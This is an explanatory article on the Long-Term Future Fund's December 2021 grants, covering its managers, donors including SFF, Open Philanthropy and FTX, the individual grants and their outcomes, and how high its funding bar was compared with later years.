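# The Long-Term Future Fund's December 2021 grants

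## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and where did its money come from in late 2021?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to individuals and new projects concerned with humanity's long-term future. It operated from 2017 to 2026 within EA Funds, an organisation that ran several donor-supported grant funds in the effective altruism community, a movement trying to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Its managers held the longtermist view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Most of the fund's work concerned global catastrophic risks, and Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, named advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics as the main ones.

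The fund's managers occasionally published payout reports, which listed the amount and purpose of each grant in a batch and often the evaluator's reasons. *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covers late 2021 and gives a total of $2,081,577 for 34 grantees. It came out on 18 August 2022, when money for longtermist projects was plentiful. Much of that money came from the crypto exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy twelve weeks later.

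### Managers and applications

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF* that few other funders made grants in AI safety when the fund started. Nick Beckstead managed it alone in its first year. A committee later took over, and Matt Wage became its chair in mid-2019, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). Asya Bergal joined in June 2020 and succeeded Wage in February 2021.

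Bergal was appointed as part of a wider recruitment in which EA Funds considered 66 new candidates for three of its funds. It found them through its own networks and set them work tests that included evaluating a grant. It kept the process private because it wanted people whose judgment and trustworthiness it could check against a track record. For the LTFF it chose Bergal, then a researcher at AI Impacts, Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong, and Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in AI at Berkeley. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, joined that spring as a guest manager and later became a permanent one. These four evaluated the late-2021 grants. EA Funds acknowledged that the team's expertise was mostly in AI and broad strategy, and planned to take outside advice on other risks.

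The fund's managers all had other work. Bergal had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder in this field. EA Funds considered her double role and expected the benefits to outweigh the downsides. When she stepped down, Bergal recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) that managers gave the fund roughly 3 to 10 hours a week.

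Until 2021, the fund ran three grant rounds a year, each of which drew about 50 applications and gave away about $450,000 on average. The early 2021 round drew 129 applications, according to Bergal's appeal to donors that March, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (2021). The managers turned down 33 without full evaluation (a "desk rejection", usually for a proposal unrelated to the fund's purpose). They discussed each of the other 96 in its own shared document and scored the proposals. Approval didn't have to be unanimous. Bergal told a commenter that the managers gave a lot of weight to one colleague's strong enthusiasm, and that many past grants had fallen below the bar for at least one of them.

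By the time of the next payout report, the fund had replaced its deadlines with rolling applications. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, estimated that the form took less than an hour, though another commenter knew someone who had probably spent more than 30 hours on it and who got a large raise and a better job out of the grant. The chair assigned each application to a manager, who weighed the proposal and might also interview the applicant or ask for references. As the number of applications rose, usually only one manager reviewed each, and Bergal gave a second opinion. The December 2021 report lists each grant under the manager who evaluated it.

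Approved applicants could ask to be left out of the public report, and two did in this cycle. The managers showed grantees their write-ups before publishing them. Some projects were too open-ended for a charity to fund safely, because work such as "independent study" may have no demonstrable public benefit. The fund could recommend these grants to a private donor instead, and in late 2021 it did so twice, for a total of $110,000. Three other grantees withdrew after being approved for a total of $102,000.

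Bergal considers the switch to rolling applications the biggest change she pushed for. She guesses that it raised the fund's impact considerably by bringing in people whom other funders, with narrower remits or fixed deadlines, would never have seen. It also made the work harder for part-time managers, who could no longer set aside one busy stretch per round. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer, and the mean wait over the fund's whole history had reached 54 days by the time Bergal left. She described the fund as having gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

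### From $1.35 million a year to $10 million

The fund gave away about $1.35 million a year in 2019 and 2020. The new team's first payout report, the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), covers more than that amount in grants over a few months, though part of it falls in late 2020. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues published a second report, *July 2021*, and the December report came next. The last column of the table shows the average grant size.

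| Period | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | about $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| November 2020 to spring 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | $61,000 |
| To July 2021 | 18 | $982,469 | $55,000 |
| August to December 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | $61,000 |
| 2022 | about 250 | about $10 million | $40,000 |

The three 2021 reports add up to $4.7 million. Spending in the calendar year was somewhat lower, because the total includes a portion from 2020 and the fund expected to get up to $220,000 back from other funders. Both amounts are towards the low end of the $3–8 million that the managers had forecast in the spring. In the copy on the EA Funds website, *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives the December figure as $2,123,577 in its heading and $2,081,577 in its text. The managers did not explain the $42,000 difference.

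The fund grew in 2021 by making larger grants and in 2022 by making more of them. The average grant rose by more than half in 2021, probably because applicants were asking for more. Bergal wrote in the March appeal that the average request had risen from about $50,000 in a comparable 2019 round to about $80,000, partly because people proposed larger or longer projects and partly because they asked for higher salaries. In 2022 the average grant fell back to roughly its old level, while the number of grants rose sharply. From March 2022 to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications, compared with 211 in all of 2020, and made 263 grants.

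### Two large donors

The fund's ordinary donations did not keep pace. In March 2021 Bergal warned that the current grant round would use up most of the balance, and asked readers to donate. One reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't just give the LTFF $1 million a year. Bergal answered that the managers would probably seek money from institutions if the gap persisted, and that they had just applied for about $1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF is a grant programme that advises a few wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on projects concerned with humanity's survival. By July, the LTFF had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF.

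In the second half of the year the managers applied to institutions for money again, so that they could make every grant they judged to be above the bar for longtermist spending. At the end of 2021 the fund received $1,417,000 through SFF and $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy, exactly $4 million in total. It looks as if Open Philanthropy topped up Tallinn's gift to reach a round target, but Bergal and colleagues do not say so. The total was nearly twice what the fund paid out between August and December. Because it came so late, much of it must have gone to the grants of 2022.

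The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes the unusual procedure used to allocate the SFF money. Six recommenders each drew up a function for every applicant, giving the value of an additional dollar at each level of funding. The donors drew up similar functions for how far they wished to defer to each recommender. Software then simulated many ways to delegate the money, and the donors made final adjustments. The procedure favours projects that at least one recommender is keen on over projects that everyone mildly likes. The LTFF's grant was the largest on the published list, at about 15 percent of the $9.6 million total, and came entirely from Tallinn.

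Habryka was one of the six recommenders advising SFF's donors, and Bergal was on Open Philanthropy's staff, so an LTFF manager had a working role at each institution. Nothing suggests that either of them steered the money improperly, and some overlap was hard to avoid in a field with so few experienced grantmakers. But the overlap makes these grants weaker evidence of outside confidence in the LTFF than the amounts alone would imply.

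In the December report, Bergal guessed that smaller donors could no longer sustain the fund's grantmaking and that it would continue to rely mainly on larger ones. When a reader asked why the report had taken more than eight months to appear, Parikh replied that writing such reports competed with making grants for the managers' limited time. He added that a large proportion of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, which he thought reduced the need for transparency, except as a way to encourage good norms and guide future projects.

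### How much money there was

The LTFF was appealing for donations in a year that people remember for its abundance, but a handful of very rich donors held that wealth. In *Is effective altruism growing?*, published in July 2021 by the effective altruism careers charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed around $46 billion to the movement. That sum had grown by about 37 percent a year since 2015. Donors were giving around $420 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of the total committed.

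In a talk that autumn, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd called these numbers very rough and said they could be off by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about $9 billion to $230 billion. They also cover all the causes that effective altruists support, including global health and farm animals, so the longtermist share was smaller. Most of the "committed" money was wealth that its owners intended to give away someday. Much of the growth came from the rising fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who is the main source of Open Philanthropy's funds, as shares of Facebook and his later company Asana went up.

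The LTFF was small by comparison, even allowing for a wide margin of error. Its spending in 2021 was about 1 percent of what the movement gave away that year, and the $4 million from SFF and Open Philanthropy was less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated stock. Todd described a "funding overhang", meaning there was more money than people and projects ready to use it. The LTFF's managers came to see their own position the same way once the large donors had stepped in. Zhang, who joined them in January 2022, wrote in the comments on the December report that they were "absolutely more restricted by having great grant applications than by money".

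### FTX

FTX contributed to this sense of plenty well before it funded much. The forum version of *Is effective altruism growing?* credits "spectacular asset returns" and the creation of FTX with tipping the balance back towards funding. But the dates suggest that the December 2021 grants were not FTX grants. The managers paid them between August and December 2021 (a line at the top of the payout report gives July as the start). The FTX Future Fund, which distributed the exchange's money to longtermist projects on a large scale, launched publicly only in late February 2022. The payout report lists no FTX money among the Long-Term Future Fund's sources.

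The report appeared in August 2022, when the Future Fund was fully active. On 11 November 2022, the Future Fund's staff announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) that they had resigned and could no longer process grants. The first signatory, Nick Beckstead, had once managed the LTFF and was still one of its advisers in 2021. FTX filed for bankruptcy the same day (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*).

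The LTFF seems to have received some FTX money in the meantime. By then EA Funds was legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, and the FTX estate demanded back what the exchange had given them. In a forum thread that Habryka started about the American charity's $22.5 million settlement, a commenter who had read the court filing reported that about $750,000 of the 2022 transfers had been earmarked for the LTFF. If that is right, the FTX money equaled 7 or 8 percent of what the fund gave away in 2022. The thread also mentions about $2.7 million in transfers from 2018 and 2019, without a breakdown by project, so the LTFF could have received a small FTX-linked gift before 2021.

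The two charities repaid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The money came from FTX's own gifts or from donors who had agreed to this use, so the repayment did not draw on ordinary donations to the LTFF.

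## What did the fund pay for, and what came of it?

Bergal and colleagues list 32 of the 34 grants, worth $1,775,102 in total. That total includes the two grants that private donors paid. The managers did not sort the grants by cause, so the table below does so, judging by each grant's stated purpose. A few could have gone into a different row.

| Area | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
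| AI | 16 | $1,209,075 | 68% |
| Biosecurity | 6 | $352,010 | 20% |
| Everything else | 10 | $214,017 | 12% |

Most of the grants were small, with a median of $21,285, but the three largest accounted for 45 percent of the money. One of those three paid for an undergraduate degree in biology and made up 71 percent of the biosecurity total. Without it, biosecurity's share of the money would be about 7 percent and AI's 79 percent. The last row includes projects as different as voting reform, a study of islands that could survive a nuclear winter, and a Nordic conference for researchers who study threats to humanity's survival.

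### Gaps in the record

The combined size of the two unreported grants is uncertain. It should equal the published total minus the listed grants, but Bergal and colleagues give two conflicting totals and do not say whether either includes the referred grants. The sources also disagree about the funding for Noemi Dreksler's surveys of public and expert opinion on AI. The December report gives $99,551 for two years of this work. *Grants*, a list from ARM Fund, which the LTFF's grantmakers launched in December 2023 to work only on AI risk, gives $231,608. A later top-up might explain the difference.

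Depending on these choices, the unreported grants total about $174,000 to $458,000, assuming that the totals exclude the three grants that applicants withdrew. The unreported grants were probably larger than most of the grants on the list.

The reasons given for the grants are also incomplete, because ten have only a one-line description. Most of these are small, but one is the fourth-largest on the list, $121,672 over two years for Caroline Jeanmaire to do a PhD in public policy with a focus on AI safety. Bergal said future reports would probably include longer write-ups only for large or especially interesting grants.

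### Salaries, degrees and free time

About two-thirds of the money went to individuals. Much of it paid people to do research for a few months outside a normal job, at rates that varied widely. One anonymous researcher with a strong record in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend) got $90,000 for six months, or $15,000 a month. Benedikt Hoeltgen, who had moved from philosophy to machine learning during a master's degree, got $19,020, or less than $2,000 a month, for ten months of research with a group at Oxford.

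In several cases the evaluator relied heavily on someone else's judgment. Aysajan Eziz got $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Habryka had little information about Eziz, but he thought highly of Wentworth's work and wanted more people to join it. He also did not look deeply into the grant for David Manheim, a $70,000 salary for work on biological risk and policy. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had wanted to work with Manheim but could not pay him, and Habryka took its interest as a sufficient recommendation.

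About $480,000, or 27 percent of the listed money, went to degree costs and student living expenses. Besides funding the biology degree and Jeanmaire's PhD, the fund gave $90,000 to Chad DeChant, a final-year computer science student at Columbia working on AI agents that accurately report their own actions. DeChant had changed advisers to pursue the topic, and the new adviser had no grant to support him. Gleave thought the research might plausibly help with long-term safety, and noted that many of the policy jobs DeChant was interested in require a PhD.

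Three grants of a less common kind, worth $67,355 in total, paid for people's time. Hubinger approved them because he believed that many good researchers spent too little on their own productivity. One gave David Reber, another Columbia doctoral student, $20,000 to outsource tasks and read about AI safety. Hubinger would not pay to release Reber from his teaching duties, because he thought the teaching was probably useful and was unsure about Reber's research at that stage.

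The fund also gave Logan McNichols $3,200 to pay people to test a training method for forecasters, who normally wait months or years to learn whether they were right. Participants would instead "forecast" events that had already happened and check the answer immediately. They would work in pairs, with one person gathering information and the other making the prediction, so that the forecaster wouldn't stumble on the answer. Habryka did not evaluate the grant in much depth because it was so small.

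### The three largest grants

The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) received $305,000, the largest grant on the list. The programme pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with mentors in AI alignment for a summer project. Hubinger recommended it mainly because strong mentors had agreed to take part. His main worry was that fellows with little background in AI safety would go back to their old fields afterwards, but he thought the programme was worth funding to find out whether they would.

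The first PIBBSS fellowship ran for 12 weeks in 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Each fellow could receive $3,000 a month, so stipends alone would have come to about $180,000. The organisers judged in their own review that 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that the programme had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

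Hubinger's worry had not come true by then, though the organisers admitted it was largely too early to tell. But fellows published little during the summer, partly because academic careers reward finished papers over quick online posts. Projects that tried to apply ideas from other disciplines to current machine learning systems also struggled, and the ones that succeeded tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning, even though the programme was designed to bring in people from other fields. According to a later fundraising appeal by PIBBSS, one project from 2022, on how reinforcement learning might model the way people learn as they develop, came out only in 2024, at the CogSci conference.

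The fellowship continued and became more selective about experience. By its third year, PIBBSS reported more senior fellows and more research ready for publication, and the LTFF was still one of its funders. Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,686,290 in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship keeps the old name. In its call for applicants to a Cape Town cohort starting in November 2026, PIBBSS said it had more than 73 alumni, some of them now at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities.

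The best outside evidence on whether such people stay is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which collected 647 online profiles of participants in nine fellowships. Roughly 80 percent of the alumni still worked in AI safety, though Clay had no formal definition of such work and called the figure directional. Only 31 of the profiles came from PIBBSS. Still, if anything like that rate holds for PIBBSS, Hubinger's fear was mostly unfounded.

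The fund gave $250,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, so that Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, could have a software library built for "Seldonian" machine learning. A Seldonian algorithm, named after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, lets users set a limit on a model's behaviour and choose how much risk of breaking it they will accept. For example, they can require that the rate of favourable decisions differ by no more than 15 percentage points between men and women, with 99.9 percent confidence.

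The algorithm splits the data in two. It trains a model on one part to perform well within the limit. It then tests the model on the other part and uses a statistical bound to calculate whether the limit will hold for new data. If the model passes, the user gets it. If it fails, or if there is too little data to be confident, the user gets only a notice that the algorithm found no solution.

Hubinger liked the general framework because it put real safety concerns at the centre, but he was less excited about the existing algorithms. His biggest reservation was that Thomas had very little experience hiring or managing engineers, so Hubinger and BERI helped him with that. This seems to have worked, as BERI hired Austin Hoag, a former astrophysicist who had become a software developer, and the first version came out in September 2022, according to Seldonian ML's *Changelog*. The developers later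 added support for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine learning libraries.

*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues) demonstrates the software on made-up house prices, requiring predictions to be about equally accurate in two zip codes. Standard linear regression always broke this requirement and the Seldonian model never did, but the Seldonian model was less accurate overall and needed about 1,000 data points before it could produce anything.

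So the grant produced what it was meant to, but its value for the long-term future is harder to see. Hoag and colleagues describe the toolkit as a usable version of an algorithm that Thomas and others had already published, and Hubinger had been least excited about existing algorithms. Their examples are about loans, house prices and insulin pumps. Similar guarantees might someday matter for much more powerful systems, but someone would first have to express the relevant dangers as measurable limits. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard even for a chess robot that might break a child's finger.

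The third large grant, also $250,000, covered four years of tuition, housing and meals for a student from Belgium to take a biology degree at the University of California San Diego. The student hoped to work on reducing existential risks from biology. Bergal had a positive reference from a biosecurity researcher, and found in conversation that the student had a reasonable grasp of the subject. She thought that attending a good American or British university improves career prospects and puts students near others who work on the long-term future. She relied partly on a website that ranked San Diego tenth in the world for biological sciences.

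Bergal said she worried that undergraduate funding might attract people who only pretend to care about a priority cause. Her account also gives reason to doubt the size of the benefit, because the student expected to work for a few years to save up, or take out a large loan, if the grant was refused. The grant may therefore have helped the student start earlier and avoid debt more than it made the education possible. That can matter a lot to someone choosing between a modestly paid research career and a lucrative one, but Bergal did not make that argument or estimate how much difference the grant would make.

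### Approval voting

The Center for Election Science received $50,000 for its campaigns to introduce approval voting in American cities. Under this system, voters can choose as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Gleave expected it to favour politicians with broad appeal over extreme ones, and so make government more stable. He was unsure whether it was better than ranked-choice voting, but thought both were much better than the usual system, in which each voter chooses one candidate. He also considered a possible drawback, that electing fewer extreme candidates might make government less dynamic.

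The Center had already won ballot initiatives in Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri, at an average cost of $10 per voter, according to Gleave. At that rate, $50,000 would bring approval voting to a town of about 5,000 voters. Gleave acknowledged that most local governments matter little for the long-term future. He thought the reform could most plausibly affect it if successful cities set an example for new international institutions or whole countries. He saw a smaller benefit in better choices for Congress and doubted that the reform would change presidential elections soon. When only two candidates have a real chance, approval voting and the existing system give effectively the same result.

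Aaron Hamlin, the Center's director, objected in the comments the day after the report came out that the write-up treated local reform as the Center's only goal and ignored its point that statewide ballot initiatives could bring approval voting to elections for Congress and the presidency. He also said the cost figure was wrong. Gleave replied that the managers had accidentally published an old draft, written before the Center gave its feedback, and had replaced it. The new version acknowledged the possible route to Congress.

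Gleave conceded some points but remained sceptical about presidential elections, and said Hamlin had never answered his argument about two-candidate races. He granted that his rough cost figure counted the Center's whole budget, including long-term work that does not win any immediate campaign. But he argued that the Center had presumably started with the easiest cities, so later victories might cost more. Hamlin accepted that the reply fairly addressed his concerns.

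Later events have weakened the case for the grant. In April 2025 North Dakota banned approval voting and ranked-choice voting statewide, overriding the choice of Fargo's voters. St. Louis still used approval voting in its mayoral primary in March 2025, and Missouri's 2024 ban on ranked-choice voting exempted the city's system. Gleave's argument depended on local successes spreading, and he did not discuss the possibility that a state legislature would undo one.

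### Small studies

Nick Wilson's study of island refuges cost $27,000 and was finished by the time the report appeared. Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago in New Zealand, hired a research assistant to find out which islands could survive a catastrophe that blocks sunlight, such as a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. Gleave considered such disasters plausible and fairly neglected, and stated no reservations about the project.

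The study found that some places could probably grow enough food to feed their populations through a nuclear winter. But food alone would not guarantee that a technological society could continue if trade broke down, which suggests that planners of island refuges should also worry about what the islands import. Wilson's team had already released preprints of the main study, later published in *Risk Analysis*, and of another on New Zealand's ability to feed itself.

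Some even smaller grants also led to published work. James Smith got $8,324 to write about how open science, which encourages researchers to share data and methods freely, can conflict with biosecurity. He and Jonas Sandbrink published a paper on the subject in *PLOS Biology* in April 2022. Chelsea Liang got $5,000 for a policy paper on monitoring for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. It appeared in *Health Security* in 2023. Both grants look like good value, although the authors might have finished the papers anyway.

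Anson Ho got $4,800 to study how quickly AI might advance once it nears human abilities. He had recently graduated in physics and was new to the field, but Gleave thought his strong technical background gave him a good chance of making progress on the question. The clearer result of the grant is Ho's later career studying trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI.

The fund made a larger grant for the same kind of work to Dreksler, who ran surveys. Bergal was particularly interested in a planned survey of economists. She also liked the idea of one person specialising in surveys and becoming fast enough to collect data cheaply whenever other researchers needed it for a decision. Dreksler and her collaborators later published "a number of important surveys", according to ARM Fund's *Noemi Dreksler*. This is the funders' own assessment of their grant, and they give no examples of decisions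 the surveys changed.

### The chair's highlights

Bergal picked out three of the public grants as among the most exciting in advance: $50,000 for Wentworth's alignment research, $60,000 for Peter Hartree's independent study, and $18,000 for Nicholas Whitaker to write and build connections between longtermists and "progress studies", a community interested in the causes of human progress. These grants made up 7 percent of the listed money, and none was among the three largest. Private donors paid for Wentworth's and Hartree's grants, so the LTFF's own donations covered only Whitaker's $18,000.

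Both projects had seemed too open-ended for the charity to fund, though the managers intended to pay for work like Wentworth's themselves in future. Hartree had worked at 80,000 Hours for several years and had excellent references from colleagues there. Habryka also thought it was healthy for people at effective altruist organisations to reconsider their careers occasionally, and knew that few of them earned enough to save up for it.

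Hartree reported on the grant in a comment on Bergal and colleagues' report. He had spent less than expected, so six months of funding lasted eleven. A long period of low mood, perhaps made worse by a Covid infection, had slowed his studies to about a fifth of their earlier pace. But he had since started several projects, including audio versions of papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a tool for handling comments in Google Docs. Other funders paid for some of this work, but Hartree said the grant had let him explore all of it at the start.

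One of these projects was to digitise the unpublished papers of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who died in 2017. Hartree began asking about the archive on a Wednesday and had funding by Friday.

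## How high was the funding bar?

A good project could find money quickly in August 2022, as Hartree's did, but it is less clear how good a project had to be to win an LTFF grant in late 2021. Bergal and colleagues refer to a "bar for longtermist spending", meaning the lowest expected value at which a funder will still pay for something, but they don't say where it was. The closest measure in their report is the acceptance rate, which was 54 percent, excluding desk rejections.

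### Scores and thresholds

The fund explained its bar in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, August 2023), when it was short of money and wanted to show donors what more money would fund. One manager takes the lead on each application, weighs its benefits and drawbacks against its cost, and gives it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, which it has raised twice. The table shows how an application with an average score of 2.2 would fare.

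| Period | Threshold | Result for a score of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | Passes by 0.2 |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Fails by 0.3 |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | Fails by 0.7 |

The bar first rose when FTX collapsed and longtermist funding shrank. Zhang and Parikh do not say when the fund began using a bar of 2.0, but it probably applied to the late-2021 grants.

The scores are less exact than they look. In principle, zero means that a grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score means that it would do harm. But one manager said in the comments that they gave low positive scores to grants that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such grants a negative score and offered to change it. The managers also scored carefully only near the threshold, because they mainly wanted to judge how likely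 a grant was to be good enough. A score of 2.5 therefore does not mean that a grant was 25 percent better than one that scored 2.0. By 2023, most applications had only one reviewer besides Bergal, so the "average" may often have come from one or two people.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated in the paper *April 2023* that the first rise in the bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants made earlier in 2022, assuming that the managers' scores were consistent. The same share of the December 2021 list would be nine or ten grants.

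### Between the old bar and the new one

Zhang and Parikh illustrated the thresholds with fictional grants. Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score and worked out how far down the list a given sum would reach. They then picked applications at random from each band, and Zhang altered and blended them into representative examples.

With about $5 million to spend over six months, the fund could pay for everything that scored above 2.5, and with $7.5 million, everything above 2.0. Four examples fall between those scores. One is a $10,000 workshop on project management for staff at longtermist organisations, and another is $58,000 for a junior researcher to hire a communications firm to train people at such organisations. The third would give a computer science graduate $85,000 for a year of theoretical AI research, although earlier funding to learn about machine learning safety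 had led to nothing substantial. The fourth is $11,000 for extra human evaluations in studies of how to fine-tune language models. None of these is obviously frivolous, but the first two would only help existing organisations work a little better.

Zhang also described a common type of borderline applicant, a student or recent graduate of a top university who wants to do independent research or read about global risks. The applicant has shown some interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional, and the managers don't find the proposal very compelling. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score a bit below 2.5, just above the old bar. The December 2021 list has some broadly similar requests, such as $2,230 for six weeks of self-study in data science and forecasting, but the managers did not publish the scores.

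Funding the applications above a bar of 2.0 also cost much less in 2021 than it would have two years later. Before November 2022, the fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months, because it had not received enough applications above the old bar. By 2023 it was receiving more applications, and better ones.

If the fund had $10 million, it might add grants that Zhang and Parikh placed below even the old bar. They said the fund had never set its bar that low. These grants included two master's degrees, one in philosophy for $12,000 and one in conflict and security for $75,000. Yet in 2021 the fund had agreed to spend $250,000 on an undergraduate degree.

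This is not strictly a contradiction, because the fictional examples leave out most of what managers know about a real applicant. Zhang and Parikh warned that an applicant's quality and fit for the project matter a lot, so an outstanding biology student could score higher than an average philosophy student. Bergal had a reference and a conversation to go on. But the undergraduate degree cost more than three times as much as the more expensive master's, so it needed more than three times the expected benefit to be equally good value. The same grant probably would not have met the bar in 2023.

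### What the 54 percent shows

Nuño Sempere, a researcher who tries to estimate the value of charitable projects, commented on the report that the 54 percent acceptance rate seemed "pretty high". He wondered if people should be applying far more often. Zhang agreed that they should, because good applications were scarcer than money.

Zhang thought that an acceptance rate of about half was normal for the kind of people who applied, and cited an Open Philanthropy programme for longtermist community building. Of the 94 applications it received, about 24 seemed unrelated to its purpose. It funded 25 of the others and rejected 28, an acceptance rate of 47 percent. That excludes 15 applications that Open Philanthropy passed on to the LTFF or its sister fund for community projects. If those count as refusals, the rate falls to about 37 percent. Still, the example suggests that the LTFF was not unusually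 lax by the standards of its field. It doesn't show whether those standards were too low, since both funders were working at a time when funding was plentiful.

The fund's own rates in other years make a better comparison, but the managers did not always count in the same way.

| Period | Without desk rejections | All applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | 16% (34 of 211) |
| August to December 2021 | 54% | not given |
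| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | not given | 30% (263 of 878) |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

Bergal, posting as abergal, gave the counts for 2020 and for the year to March 2023. She described the larger numbers as applications received, so they probably include desk rejections, though she did not mention these. If so, comparing 54 percent with 16 percent greatly exaggerates how much easier it had become to get a grant.

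The overall acceptance rate for late 2021 can only be estimated. A reader asked for the number of desk rejections, but Zhang, who did not handle them, did not give one. The managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. If they did the same in late 2021, they accepted about 40 percent of all applications. But Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, or about 175 in five months, and 34 grants would be only 19 percent of those. The estimates may differ because many applicants were still waiting for a decision at the end of the year, or because the managers desk-rejected more than usual. On either estimate, the fund accepted a larger share than in 2020, though most applicants did not get a grant.

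A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of a low bar, because a strong group of applicants would also produce one. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund later accepted 159 of the 672 applications it did not desk-reject, less than half the previous rate. Zhang and Parikh had written in August 2023 that applications were unusually good compared with the previous three years. They were appealing for donations at the time, but if they were right, weaker applicants cannot explain the fall, and the higher bar probably does.

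### Should the bar fall when money is plentiful?

A funder that starts with the best projects will reach weaker ones as it spends more. Rejecting a project helps only if the money will later fund a better one. So a funder with more money has reason to accept projects it would once have rejected.

Sempere quantified a version of this argument in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older study that he published in 2026. He imagined that everyone working to prevent existential catastrophes spent all their money and eliminated the risk. Dividing the money by the risk gives a price that such funders should be eager to pay, about $5.4 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed (range $1.5 million to $13.2 million). If their capital doubled and the risk stayed the same, that price would double.

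But this calculation uses the whole stock of money, so a brief glut should not change the price much. In 2021 the glut looked likely to last, given how fast Todd thought the committed money was growing.

Zhang and Parikh explained that the LTFF evened out its spending over months, but generally not over years. After a windfall, it would look for more applicants and lower its bar. The managers did not consider themselves experts on how much longtermist money there would be in future, and thought donors could judge that for themselves. They also thought that money would earn less in the fund's bank account than in its donors' investments, and donors had complained in the past when funds were slow to give money away.

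Open Philanthropy planned over decades, but it had trouble finding a steady bar too. In its *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that a funder should ideally estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant, and refuse anything worse than the worst grant it would otherwise ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but never got numbers he trusted enough to act on.

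Open Philanthropy ranked its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, a period that included late 2021, and looked for a cut-off that would keep spending sustainable. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55 percent of the money would have met the new standard. The LTFF's refusal to save across years therefore cannot fully explain its low bar, since a funder with a much longer horizon had also been making grants that it later considered below its standard.

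The main objection to a low bar is that the money is gone when better projects turn up, and this happened to the LTFF in 2023. In July it had $992,871 in reserve, about enough for one month at its recent rate of spending. Of the grants above its bar, it had put about the bottom 40 percent on hold. Zhang and Parikh, posting as Linch and calebp, asked for help the next month in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023). Habryka wrote there that the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. Many could not wait, and he expected them to go unfunded.

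Parikh guessed that $100 was as useful to the fund then as $140 would be three months later. Tyler Maule, a commenter, found that hard to believe, because the fund could pay half of each stipend immediately and the rest when large donors came through. But even a much smaller difference would have justified saving some money from 2021. Cash would also have done better than many donors' investments. Zhang and Parikh thought the poor performance of tech stocks and crypto had partly caused the shortage.

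If 28 percent of the money in the fund's late-2021 grants went to projects below the later bar, applying that bar at the time would have saved about $580,000. That is more than half of what the fund had in reserve in July 2023, but less than three weeks of spending at its target rate. Open Philanthropy might also have given less to the fund because it already had money, which would have offset some of the saving. Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that this could happen with ordinary donations. Until Open Philanthropy began to match gifts in 2023, an extra dollar from someone else might have led it to give the LTFF a dollar less.

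### The bar after 2023

The 2.5 threshold is the fairer of the two higher ones to apply to the 2021 grants. Bergal estimated it from the money and opportunities in the whole longtermist field, whereas the rise to 2.9 reflected the LTFF's own funding shortage. In the September 2023 Q&A thread, Zhang implied that the bar at that time was higher than it should be for longtermist funding in general.

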